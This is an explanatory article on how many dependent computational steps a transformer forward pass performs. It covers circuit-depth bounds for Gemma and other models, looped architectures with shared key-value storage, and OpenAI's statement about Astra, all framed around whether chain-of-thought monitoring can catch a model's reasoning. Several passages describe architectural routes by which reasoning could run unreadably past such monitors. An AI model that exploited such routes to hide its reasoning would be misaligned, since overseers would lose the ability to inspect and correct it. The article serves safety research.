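# Measuring how many dependent computational steps a transformer forward pass uses

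## Dependent steps, layers and token positions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The output is a probability for every token that might come next. One run from the input tokens to these probabilities is called a forward pass, and the model makes one for each token it writes.

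A dependent step in a forward pass is an operation that cannot start until the result of an earlier operation is available. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how many dependent steps a model performs in sequence before it emits a token. Counting layers does not give this number, because layers can also work in parallel, refine an answer that an earlier layer already reached, or replace a chain of steps with a shortcut.

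Much of the interest in this measurement comes from AI safety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that if serial reasoning is long enough, a transformer has to write it out, because a single forward pass has too few serial steps to complete it. How reassuring this is depends on how much reasoning a model does between one token and the next.

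### What a layer computes

Every token position has its own vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer deletes it.

A standard layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position, an attention head compares a query, computed from that position's vector, with keys computed from the vectors at the same and earlier positions. It then adds up values from those positions, weighted by how well their keys match. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs together. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on one position at a time, passing the vector through two matrices with a nonlinear function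 in between. With $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, the equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for a layer come to this:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \ldots, h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales each vector separately and so does not change which positions depend on which. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives the final vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and every layer's contribution. These contributions must be computed in order, because each layer computes its own from the stream as the earlier layers left it.

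Every vector on the right side of the attention equation comes from layer $\ell-1$ and a position no later than $t$. Applying the equations repeatedly shows that a vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ depends only on vectors from lower layers at the same or earlier positions. A result formed at one layer is therefore available only to later layers, at the same or later positions.

Suppose a value forms in layer 10 at the fifth token. Layer 11 can use it at the fifth token or any later one, because attention can carry information any distance forward in the text within one layer. Layer 10 cannot use it at the sixth token, even though that token comes later in the text, and layer 9 cannot use it at any token. Each further step that depends on a result generally needs a higher layer, so a longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel but does not allow a longer chain of dependent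 steps. A single layer can still perform two dependent operations in a row, because the MLP's input includes what attention has just added at the same position.

A model can get around the limit by generating tokens. Each token it generates enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can build on it.

In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the rule with a model that breaks it. Their Feedback Transformer lets every layer read a summary of all layers at earlier positions, including the highest ones. One task was to follow an agent on a small grid through 100 random moves (forward, turn left, turn right) and give its position. The ordinary transformer reached 68% accuracy and the feedback version 100%. On short programs with three variables, an ordinary model scored 33.7% with four layers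 and 47.4% with eight, against 99.1% with feedback. This fits the rule, since each update of a variable moves its current value one layer up. It does not show that the ordinary models had too few layers, because, as Fan and colleagues point out, a transformer could in principle work out the whole walk at once instead of move by move, and their models may have failed to learn how.

Some newer designs are also exceptions to the rule. In an ordinary transformer, the keys and values at a layer come from the output of the layer below, which caps the chain at the number of layers. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that computes them from the layer's own output, so a chain can run from one token position to the next within a single layer. At 300 million parameters, a six-layer model of this kind predicted text better than an ordinary 24-layer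 one (a loss of 2.86 against 2.892, lower being better). A looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass, is a milder exception, because the rule still holds if each application of a layer counts as a separate layer.

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Maarten Baert, 2026) describes looped models that save memory by letting several passes share storage for keys and values. With ten passes and five storage slots, pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored, so pass 1 at the next token reads the result of pass 6 at the current token. The chain of dependent steps therefore grows with the text, even though no token gets more than ten passes.

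### Available, required and used depth

"Depth" can mean three different quantities, which are often confused. Available depth is the longest chain of dependent steps that the architecture permits in one forward pass. Required depth is the shortest chain that can solve a task, given the allowed operations. Used depth is the longest chain that a given model's answer to a given input relies on.

Available depth is a property of an architecture, required depth of a task, and used depth of one model on one input. Used depth can never exceed available depth, but it can easily exceed required depth if the model uses more dependent steps than the task needs. On a single input, used depth can also fall below what the task requires in general, because the model may have memorised that answer or predicted it from a surface feature.

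A small puzzle shows how much the numbers of dependent steps, layers and token positions can differ. Three objects start in the order A B C, and eight instructions rearrange them one after another. Each instruction is one of the six permutations of three places, and the task is to give the final order. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on puzzles of this kind and described several ways a transformer might solve them.

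In this example, P means "swap the first two places", Q means "swap the last two places", and the instructions are P, Q, P, Q, Q, P, P, Q.

Someone following the instructions would update the row after each one, going from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, CBA, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. This is equivalent to composing the first permutation with the second, the result with the third, and so on to the eighth. That takes seven compositions, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

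Composition of permutations is associative, however, so the instructions can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. The pairs PQ, PQ, QP and PQ can all be composed at the same time. P followed by Q moves the first object to the end of the row (call this R), and Q followed by P moves the last object to the front (call this S), so the eight instructions become R, R, S, R. At the second level, R followed by R has the same effect as S, and S followed by R changes nothing. The third level combines these two results into S, which turns ABC into CAB. The total is still seven compositions (four, then two, then one), but the longest chain of dependent compositions is three.

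Looking up the final order in a table of every possible series of eight instructions takes one step. Three objects have 6 permutations, so the table has 6⁸ rows, or about 1.7 million. With five objects there are 120 permutations, and the table needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ rows. Because a large enough table makes any computation shallow, serious definitions of depth also limit size.

In a transformer that can do one composition per layer, the methods would leave different traces at the last token position. Li and colleagues give layer-by-layer rules for the step-by-step and pairwise methods. For eight instructions, these rules give the following results, with the table added for comparison.

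| After layer | One after another | In pairs | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | instruction 8 | instruction 8 | instruction 8 |
| 1 | instruction 8 | product of 7–8 | product of 1–8 |
| 2 | instruction 8 | product of 5–8 | product of 1–8 |
| 3 | instruction 8 | product of 1–8 | product of 1–8 |
| 7 | product of 1–8 | product of 1–8 | product of 1–8 |

The output is CAB in each case, but the used depth is seven, three or one. If the model has 32 layers, its available depth is 32 in every case. Required depth depends on which operations are allowed. If each operation combines two things, a result can depend on at most two inputs after one step, four after two and eight after three, so the task requires three steps. If the table is allowed, the task requires only one.

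Correct answers therefore give only limited information about the method. If a model with five such layers solves every instance, it cannot be composing step by step, because that would take more layers than it has. Partial methods can also raise accuracy. Every instruction in the example is a single swap, and an even number of swaps can only end in ABC, BCA or CAB. A model that tracks only whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which requires no knowledge of their order, would be right a third of the time instead of a sixth.

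### Lower bounds, upper bounds and failed searches

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which method it uses. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen value from the model's internal state. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to show which token the model would predict at that point. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal state with one from another run and check whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove the contribution of a component or a whole layer and measure what changes.

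Reading a value from a representation shows that the value is there, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A lower bound on used depth requires a verified chain of causes in successive layers. Suppose a model seems to multiply the eight permutations in pairs. A researcher overwrites the product of instructions 1–2, just after layer 1, with a different product from another run. If the pairwise account is right, the product of 1–4 should change to match at layer 2, and so should the answer. The effect must also pass through the product of 1–4, so holding that product at its old value should stop the change at layer 1 from reaching the answer. Otherwise, the two states might be contributing to the answer in parallel. If every link passes these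 tests, the answer relies on at least three compositions in a row. It may rely on more, since the researcher could have missed a longer chain.

The best-known case is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer writes to each position which token came just before it, so the position of C is marked as preceded by B. At the final B, a head in the second layer uses this mark to attend to C and copy it to the output, so it depends on the first head's result. Ablating the second-layer heads damages the behaviour, and analysis of the circuit confirms that they depend on the earlier ones. The circuit therefore gives a lower bound of two dependent attention steps, which equals the upper bound because the model has only two attention layers.

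Upper and lower bounds rarely meet in large models, where an upper bound below the total number of layers has to come from showing that late layers are not needed. If someone removes layers 11 to 32 together, passes the state after layer 10 straight to the output, and gets the same answer, then ten layers were enough for that answer. Removing the layers one at a time would not show this, because two layers may carry the same result and either can compensate if the other is removed. Barez and colleagues give redundant pathways of this kind as a reason why strict proofs of necessity are hard to get. Redundancy also makes the bound itself less certain, since the intact model may use a longer chain of steps to reach the same answer.

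If removing a layer ruins the answer, that layer may only have been converting a finished result into a form the output layer can use. The failure therefore doesn't show that the layer performed a further dependent step.

A search that finds no chain of dependent steps gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for signs that Llama and Qwen models use more layers on questions with more steps. They reasoned that later steps of a composite computation should run in later layers, where the earlier results are available, but report that they were "unable to find evidence" of this on multi-step questions. The models may solve these questions by a shallow parallel method, or they may use a deep chain whose intermediate values are in a form or at a position that the tests miss.

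### The unit of a step

Serial depth depends on the unit used to measure it. Three levels of pairwise composition take three layers if each layer performs one composition, six sublayers if attention (which fetches the partner) and the MLP (which combines the pair) count separately, and hundreds of steps if each sequential arithmetic operation counts. An approximate formula in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives 77 sequential elementary operations for one layer of a standard transformer with vectors 4,096 numbers wide and an input of 4,096 tokens. A 32-layer model would then have a depth of 32 layers, 64 sublayers or 2,464 elementary operations.

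The layer is the most convenient of these units but the least well defined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether normalisation should count as a layer, and whether attention is "deeper" than a plain matrix multiplication. Circuit depth avoids these questions by counting elementary operations, but we can learn little from the resulting count about reasoning as a person would describe it.

The hop, one link in a chained question, is the unit closest to a dependent step. Going from a city to its country is one hop, and going from that country to its currency is another. Hops do not convert into layers at a fixed rate. If a patching experiment shows that the country is in place by layer 8, and that the currency depends on it and appears by layer 20, the forward pass used at least two hops. The twelve-layer gap does not raise this bound, because the layers in between may have computed several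 dependent steps or nothing relevant.

Public statements about depth sometimes omit the unit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2026 that the computation graph depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Baert objected that this does not specify whether the figure covers a single token or a whole generated text. The distinction would hardly matter for an ordinary transformer that reasons in readable tokens, because the count restarts at each token, but for a looped model with shared storage it could be the difference between a fixed depth and one that grows with every token.

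## The longest computation the architecture permits

Available depth depends only on a model's architecture, so researchers can calculate it before training the model. They first have to choose a unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took theirs from circuit complexity, which studies how many simple operations a computation needs and how many of them must happen in order. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later published a variant.

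### Circuit depth

A circuit is a diagram of a computation. Numbers enter on input wires, pass through gates that each perform one simple operation, and leave at the output gates. No wire leads back to an earlier gate. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited processors.

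The depth depends on what a single gate may do, since a gate that computed a whole network would give every network a depth of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. The first combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. The second applies a function to a single number, provided the function consists of analytic (roughly, very smooth) pieces. Exponentials qualify, and so does ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

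A gate can add only two numbers, so a longer sum needs a tree of gates that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Summing $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up, which is 2 levels for four numbers and 12 for 4,096. Matrix multiplications, which compute many such sums in parallel, account for most of a transformer's depth.

For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the function $f_\theta$, the definition is

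$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The number of gates in $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. This limit excludes lookup tables, which grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Finding the minimum circuit depth is generally intractable, because it requires ruling out every shallower circuit for the same function. An upper bound is easy to get, because any circuit that computes the function provides one, and the network's own operations form such a circuit.

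Take a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden layers use ReLU.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies ReLU (1). The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer adds 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), sums four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), which adds 4.
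- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and sums the products (2), which adds 3.

The bound of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 is specific to this circuit, and a shallower circuit may compute the same function. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies six inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant. Adding the constant as a separate operation at the end gives a depth of 5, while including it as a seventh term in the sum gives 4.

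The theoretical minimum can underestimate a network's reasoning, because the network may perform more dependent steps than a cleverer circuit would need to compute the same thing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that for practical decisions it may be wiser to consider only circuits that experts judge natural. An upper bound counted from the network's own operations can't be an underestimate, because no answer can rely on a longer chain of steps than the network contains.

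### Where the count restarts

A model generates a thousand-token answer with a thousand forward passes. Together these passes form a very deep circuit, but a person can read the tokens produced along the way. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of computation between readable points.

To calculate the length of the longest computation, a researcher marks some nodes of the circuit as readable, always including the prompt and the final output. A depth-first search then works backwards from a readable node through everything it depends on, stopping each route at the next readable node. The depth at any point is the number of dependent steps in the operation there plus the largest depth among the operations that feed into it. The researcher repeats the search from every readable node and takes the largest depth.

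In an ordinary transformer, every token is readable, so every route ends within one forward pass. The last token has the largest total because its attention sums include the most tokens.

Whether a node is readable is a matter of judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two grounds for calling a node readable. One is that people can use its contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is that training pushed the node to imitate human text or to look good to human readers, with little pressure towards anything else.

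### The Gemma calculations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. One layer costs

$$45 + 7\log_2 D + 2\log_2 H + \log_2 M + 2\log_2 T$$

where $D$ is the width of the residual stream, $H$ the width of an attention head, $M$ the width of the MLP's hidden layer and $T$ the number of tokens that attention covers, with each logarithm rounded up. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and cost 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and cost $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Looking up the token's vector, the final normalisation and the output layer together add 48, for a total of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$.

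| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | At maximum text length | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Text length has little effect on the bound. For the 27B model, each doubling of the length adds 20, so going from about a thousand tokens to 128,000 raises the bound from 11,522 to 11,662.

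The last column comes from a program that reads a model's code and adds up the depth of each operation. It overestimates the total depth by about 28% because it misses simplifications like the one with the added constant, but it runs in seconds instead of the hours needed to do the calculation by hand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Their example has 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion are active for any one token. Its bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models are likely shallower than dense ones, which use all their parameters on every token. The comparison is loose because the program evaluated the two models at very different text lengths and because Gemma has 48 layers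 while the example has 28. Gemma's bound is 2.75 times as large, and the difference in layers alone accounts for a factor of 1.7.

A later calculation with the same program gave the opposite result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) reports a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the larger dense version. The paper attributes part of the higher figure to the way the code sorts tokens by expert for efficiency and then restores their order. The program counts the sorting although it adds no real depth. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one isolates the effect of the experts. Experts work in parallel, so there is no obvious reason why having more of them should change the depth much.

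### Recurrence and latent reasoning

The same method shows how depth grows with scale in other architectures. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width of the vectors and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The notation $O(\ldots)$ gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
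| Ordinary transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $O(L \, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | no bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a recurrent network, each layer passes a hidden state from one token to the next, so a path can take at most $L$ steps up through the layers and $T$ steps along the tokens. Continuous latent reasoning feeds the model's final vector back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token. If nobody can read these vectors, every reasoning step adds the depth of a forward pass. A version of Gemma 3 1B that reasoned this way for a thousand steps would have a depth bound of about 4.5 million.

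The result for recurrent networks is an upper bound and can be far too high for particular designs. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, normally processes one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues point out in the Redwood paper that a mathematically equivalent parallel computation has a depth that grows only logarithmically with text length. Mamba models therefore have only moderately greater depth than comparable transformers.

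The bound on depth can depend heavily on which nodes count as readable, as DiffusionGemma shows. This text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position, which is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens the model considers possible there, weighted by their probabilities. If the vectors are unreadable, Engels and colleagues calculate a bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors are readable, the count restarts at every step and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

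The higher total is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. Based on the difference between the two totals, each step after the first adds 12,435, so a typical run totals roughly 160,000 to 210,000.

To find out which assumption fits better, Engels and colleagues reduced the information in the vectors. When they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The more probable tokens were mostly guesses at the final text at or near the same position. Many of the eight looked arbitrary, because late in the process the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven have little effect. These results are decent evidence that the model doesn't need hidden content in the vectors for these tasks. Engels and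 colleagues say that the argument is not conclusive and that further training could make such vectors more opaque.

### Counting by natural-language origin

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that a company could apply before training a model, when nobody can yet test whether people understand its intermediate states. In their version, NLS depth, whether a node counts as readable depends on where its outputs come from. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node, such as text, code or images. The node may output only tokens that got their meaning from this training, apart from a few with a defined function, such as an end-of-text marker. Developers must also not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors. Finally, training may not send gradients (the signals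 that adjust the weights) backwards through the node, because that could reshape its contents to suit the next layer.

Ordinary later training doesn't change a model's NLS depth. Even if reinforcement learning turns the model's written reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in order to have a rule that can be applied in advance, and they recommend measuring actual readability separately. Conversely, DiffusionGemma counts as deep because its vectors are not tokens, even if researchers can often decode them.

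NLS depth also changes the circuit. "Polynomial in the number of parameters" describes a family of ever larger networks and sets no definite limit for a single network, so Sheffield and colleagues cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, with the model's weights built in, so several operations can merge into one gate. The small MLP from earlier turns one number into one number, so a single gate can compute it, and its depth drops from 9 to 1.

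Depth bounds shrink less for large networks. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues merged operations, packed two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value and ran normalisation in parallel with the matrix multiplications. This reduced the depth of most layers from 169 to 73 and the bound for the whole model from 4,490 to 1,954. Both bounds describe the same model, so a depth figure is useful only when compared with others calculated by the same rules.

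For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Width and text length enter only through logarithms, so the number of layers dominates. No open model that reasons in written tokens exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, if past trends continue, depth will double only every three to four years.

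Circuit depth is a flawed measure because it gives a long chain of trivial operations the same weight as a long chain of substantial ones. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, normalises small tables of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, repeating a simple calculation many times to do so. Each normalisation adds about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in total, but takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high score a misclassification, since such a calculation couldn't carry out any reasoning worth worrying about.

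### Loops that share stored keys and values

Looping normally multiplies a transformer's depth by a known factor. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice and so has the depth of a 44-layer model. This multiplication is valid only if each pass has its own storage.

While generating text, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a looped model with separate storage for each pass, pass 3 at a new token reads what pass 3 stored at earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens but not back to an earlier pass.

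If ten passes share five slots, it can:

1. At the first token, passes 1 to 5 store their keys and values in slots 1 to 5.
2. Pass 6 starts from the result of pass 5 and stores its own keys and values in slot 1, replacing those of pass 1.
3. At the second token, pass 1 reads slot 1 of the first token. What it finds there already reflects five passes of work.
4. The second token goes through five passes of its own, and its pass 6 stores a result that builds on ten passes altogether.
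5. Pass 1 at the third token reads that result, and the process repeats.

Each additional token adds five passes to the longest chain, so after $n$ tokens it has $5(n-1) + 10$ passes, or 5,005 for a thousand tokens. The model has to write tokens to get this extra depth, but they could be filler, because the intermediate results are stored in the cache.

Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that NLS depth grows linearly with the number of tokens in such a design. They attribute the idea to a 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues, which introduced the looped model Huginn. The argument covers only what the architecture allows, and a model would still have to learn to pass useful intermediate results along this route.

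### OpenAI's statement about Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built loops into its Astra model. Pachocki responded on X that he wanted to prevent a race set off by "confused reporting", and that the depth of the computation graph "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Arike, 2026, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*).

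Pachocki's statement is about depth, and it neither confirms nor denies that Astra has loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, presents the loops as fact and paraphrases OpenAI researchers as saying that they limited the use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. But neither Kahn nor Arike quotes anyone at OpenAI confirming the loops, and Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors" after the model's release. Pachocki promised more details later. His statement also predates GPT-6.2 Astra by more than two months (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November), so we can't assume it covers that model.

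"Within a factor of two" is a wide range, from half of GPT-4's depth to twice its depth, and GPT-4's depth isn't public. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures state depth as a multiple of a model whose architecture is known, which would let outsiders calculate the depth. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

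Arike also reports a different problem raised by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the Redwood paper. Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. This is a realistic possibility for looped models in general, because Huginn used 64 loops effectively even though it rarely, if ever, ran that many in training.

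It's also unclear how low a bound must be to be reassuring. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, proposed that a model relies primarily on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations avoids readable words. Roger estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, which would allow 250 passes in a row without readable words. The Redwood formula gives about 8,000 for GPT-3, with its 96 layers, 12,288-number vectors and 2,048-token texts, which would allow only twelve passes. Geoffrey Irving asked experts in circuit complexity and reported that they think a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform far more than a hundred serial operations.

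Even a low and exact bound would only limit used depth from above. The calculation needs no trained weights, so Gemma 3 27B has the same bound of 11,662 with random weights as it does after training, whether it is completing a proverb or working out a sum. Training can also change how much of the available depth a model uses without changing its NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention 2024 work by Deng and colleagues, who trained models to carry out several steps of their written reasoning inside a single forward pass.

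## How many task steps fit into a given number of layers

For many tasks, a model can complete far more steps than it has layers, because it can join later hops together before it has computed the results of the earlier ones. A thousand steps can fit into ten layers this way, so a bound on available depth doesn't determine how many steps of a task a model can complete. The simplest guess, one step per layer, is far too low for these tasks. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, gives the reasoning behind that guess, which is that each attention layer allows one round of communication between positions, so a question with k hops "usually requires at least k rounds".

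### The parallel scan

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved this for finite automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and reads a series of inputs. After each input, it moves to a state determined only by its current state and that input. Finite automata can keep track of a light switch, a piece on a board or the order of a few cards. Following the rule directly takes T dependent steps for T inputs.

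A transformer can take fewer steps by storing functions instead of states. Suppose a robot stands on a strip of three squares and can move left (L) or right (R), staying put if it is already at the edge. L takes the robot from square 1 to 1, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, which we can write as [1 1 2] without knowing where the robot is. R is [2 3 3]. Doing R and then L gives a third function, [1 2 2]. Like the eight permutations earlier, these functions can be grouped in any way when we combine them.

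Liu and colleagues' construction is a parallel scan:

1. Before the first layer, each position holds the function for its own input.
2. At layer 1, each position fetches the function from one position back, and the MLP composes it with the position's own. The result covers two inputs.
3. At layer 2, each position fetches from two positions back, and the result covers four inputs.
4. At layer l, each position fetches from 2^(l−1) positions back, and the result covers 2^l inputs.

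After ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, every position holds the combined effect of all inputs up to that point. For the moves R, L, L, R this takes two layers:

| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R = [2 3 3] | R = [2 3 3] | R = [2 3 3] |
| 2 | L = [1 1 2] | RL = [1 2 2] | RL = [1 2 2] |
| 3 | L = [1 1 2] | LL = [1 1 1] | RLL = [1 1 1] |
| 4 | R = [2 3 3] | LR = [2 2 3] | RLLR = [2 2 2] |

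The last entry means that the robot ends on square 2 wherever it started. A hundred moves would take 7 layers, and a million would take 20.

The number of states matters more than the number of inputs. An automaton with q states needs vectors of 2q + 2 numbers and an MLP width of q² + q. The strip therefore needs vectors of 8 numbers and a width of 12, while an automaton with a thousand states needs vectors of about two thousand numbers and a width of about a million.

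Facts stored in a model's weights are also hard to combine in advance. To join "country of" and "currency of" before identifying the city, a model needs a representation of the joined relation for every city. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between capacity and depth. With N entities and R relations, answering k-hop questions without written reasoning needs either vectors whose size grows like Rᵏ log N or an MLP whose width grows like N × R. With ten relations, Rᵏ rises from 10 for one hop to 10,000 for four. If the model writes out each hop, a single layer with much smaller vectors is enough.

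### Chains of links in the prompt

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, studied chains whose links all appear in the prompt. Their task, k-hop induction, repeats the operation of the induction circuit, with each hop starting where the previous one ended. For example, the string baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The closest earlier b is followed by c, so two hops give c.

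Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, with one attention head per layer and vectors that don't grow with k. The method doubles the number of hops followed from every position at each layer. If four hops lead from position 90 to position 60, and four more lead from position 60 to position 25, then position 90 can get its eight-hop result, 25, by reading the four-hop result stored at position 60.

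They also showed that depth must grow at least in proportion to log k, but this lower bound depends on the unproved one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks of computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. It states that the number of rounds such a network needs to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes grows at least like log N. These networks can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, so a much shallower solution would refute the conjecture. The bound also requires that the vector size times the number of heads grows more slowly than k, and that k grows with the length of the text. Because the bound only describes a rate of growth, it doesn't give an exact number of layers for, say, 16 hops.

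Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Four-layer models performed well on up to 4 hops, five-layer models on up to 8, and six-layer models on up to 16. Each extra layer doubled the number of hops, as in the construction.

The order of the facts can push the limit higher. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, analysed prompts that list links such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4 in any order and then give a starting point. They assumed simple rules for how information moves. In the first layer, the two halves of each link come together. In later layers, each position takes in the contents of every earlier position that shares a value with it. Under these rules, the largest number of steps S that L attention layers can complete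 lies in the range

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}$$

The powers of two come from joining two neighbouring stretches of the chain at each layer. The powers of three arise because a position that holds a middle stretch can take in the stretches on both sides of it at once, provided both come earlier in the text. With five layers, the range is 15 to 40 steps:

| After layer | Longest stretch at any link | Steps known at the last token |
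|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 to 9 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 | 8 to 27 | 7 to 13 |
| 5 | 16 to 81 | 15 to 40 |

At each layer, the last token adds a run of steps that the previous layer had combined. At the fifth layer, the number of steps it covers grows from 7 to 7 + 8 = 15 in an unfavourable order, and from 13 to 13 + 27 = 40 in the best order. Sanford and colleagues' formula also gives 15 as the most hops that five layers can cover.

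Tian and colleagues tested the range on three-layer models, where it is 3 to 4 steps. The models solved three-step problems perfectly, but accuracy was 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five. At four steps, accuracy was about 90% when the third link came after both the second and the fourth, the order the theory requires, and about 20% otherwise. This is good evidence that the rules describe these small models, but the upper limit hasn't been proven for all transformers, since a model could move information in ways the rules leave out.

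### Depth compared with width and written steps

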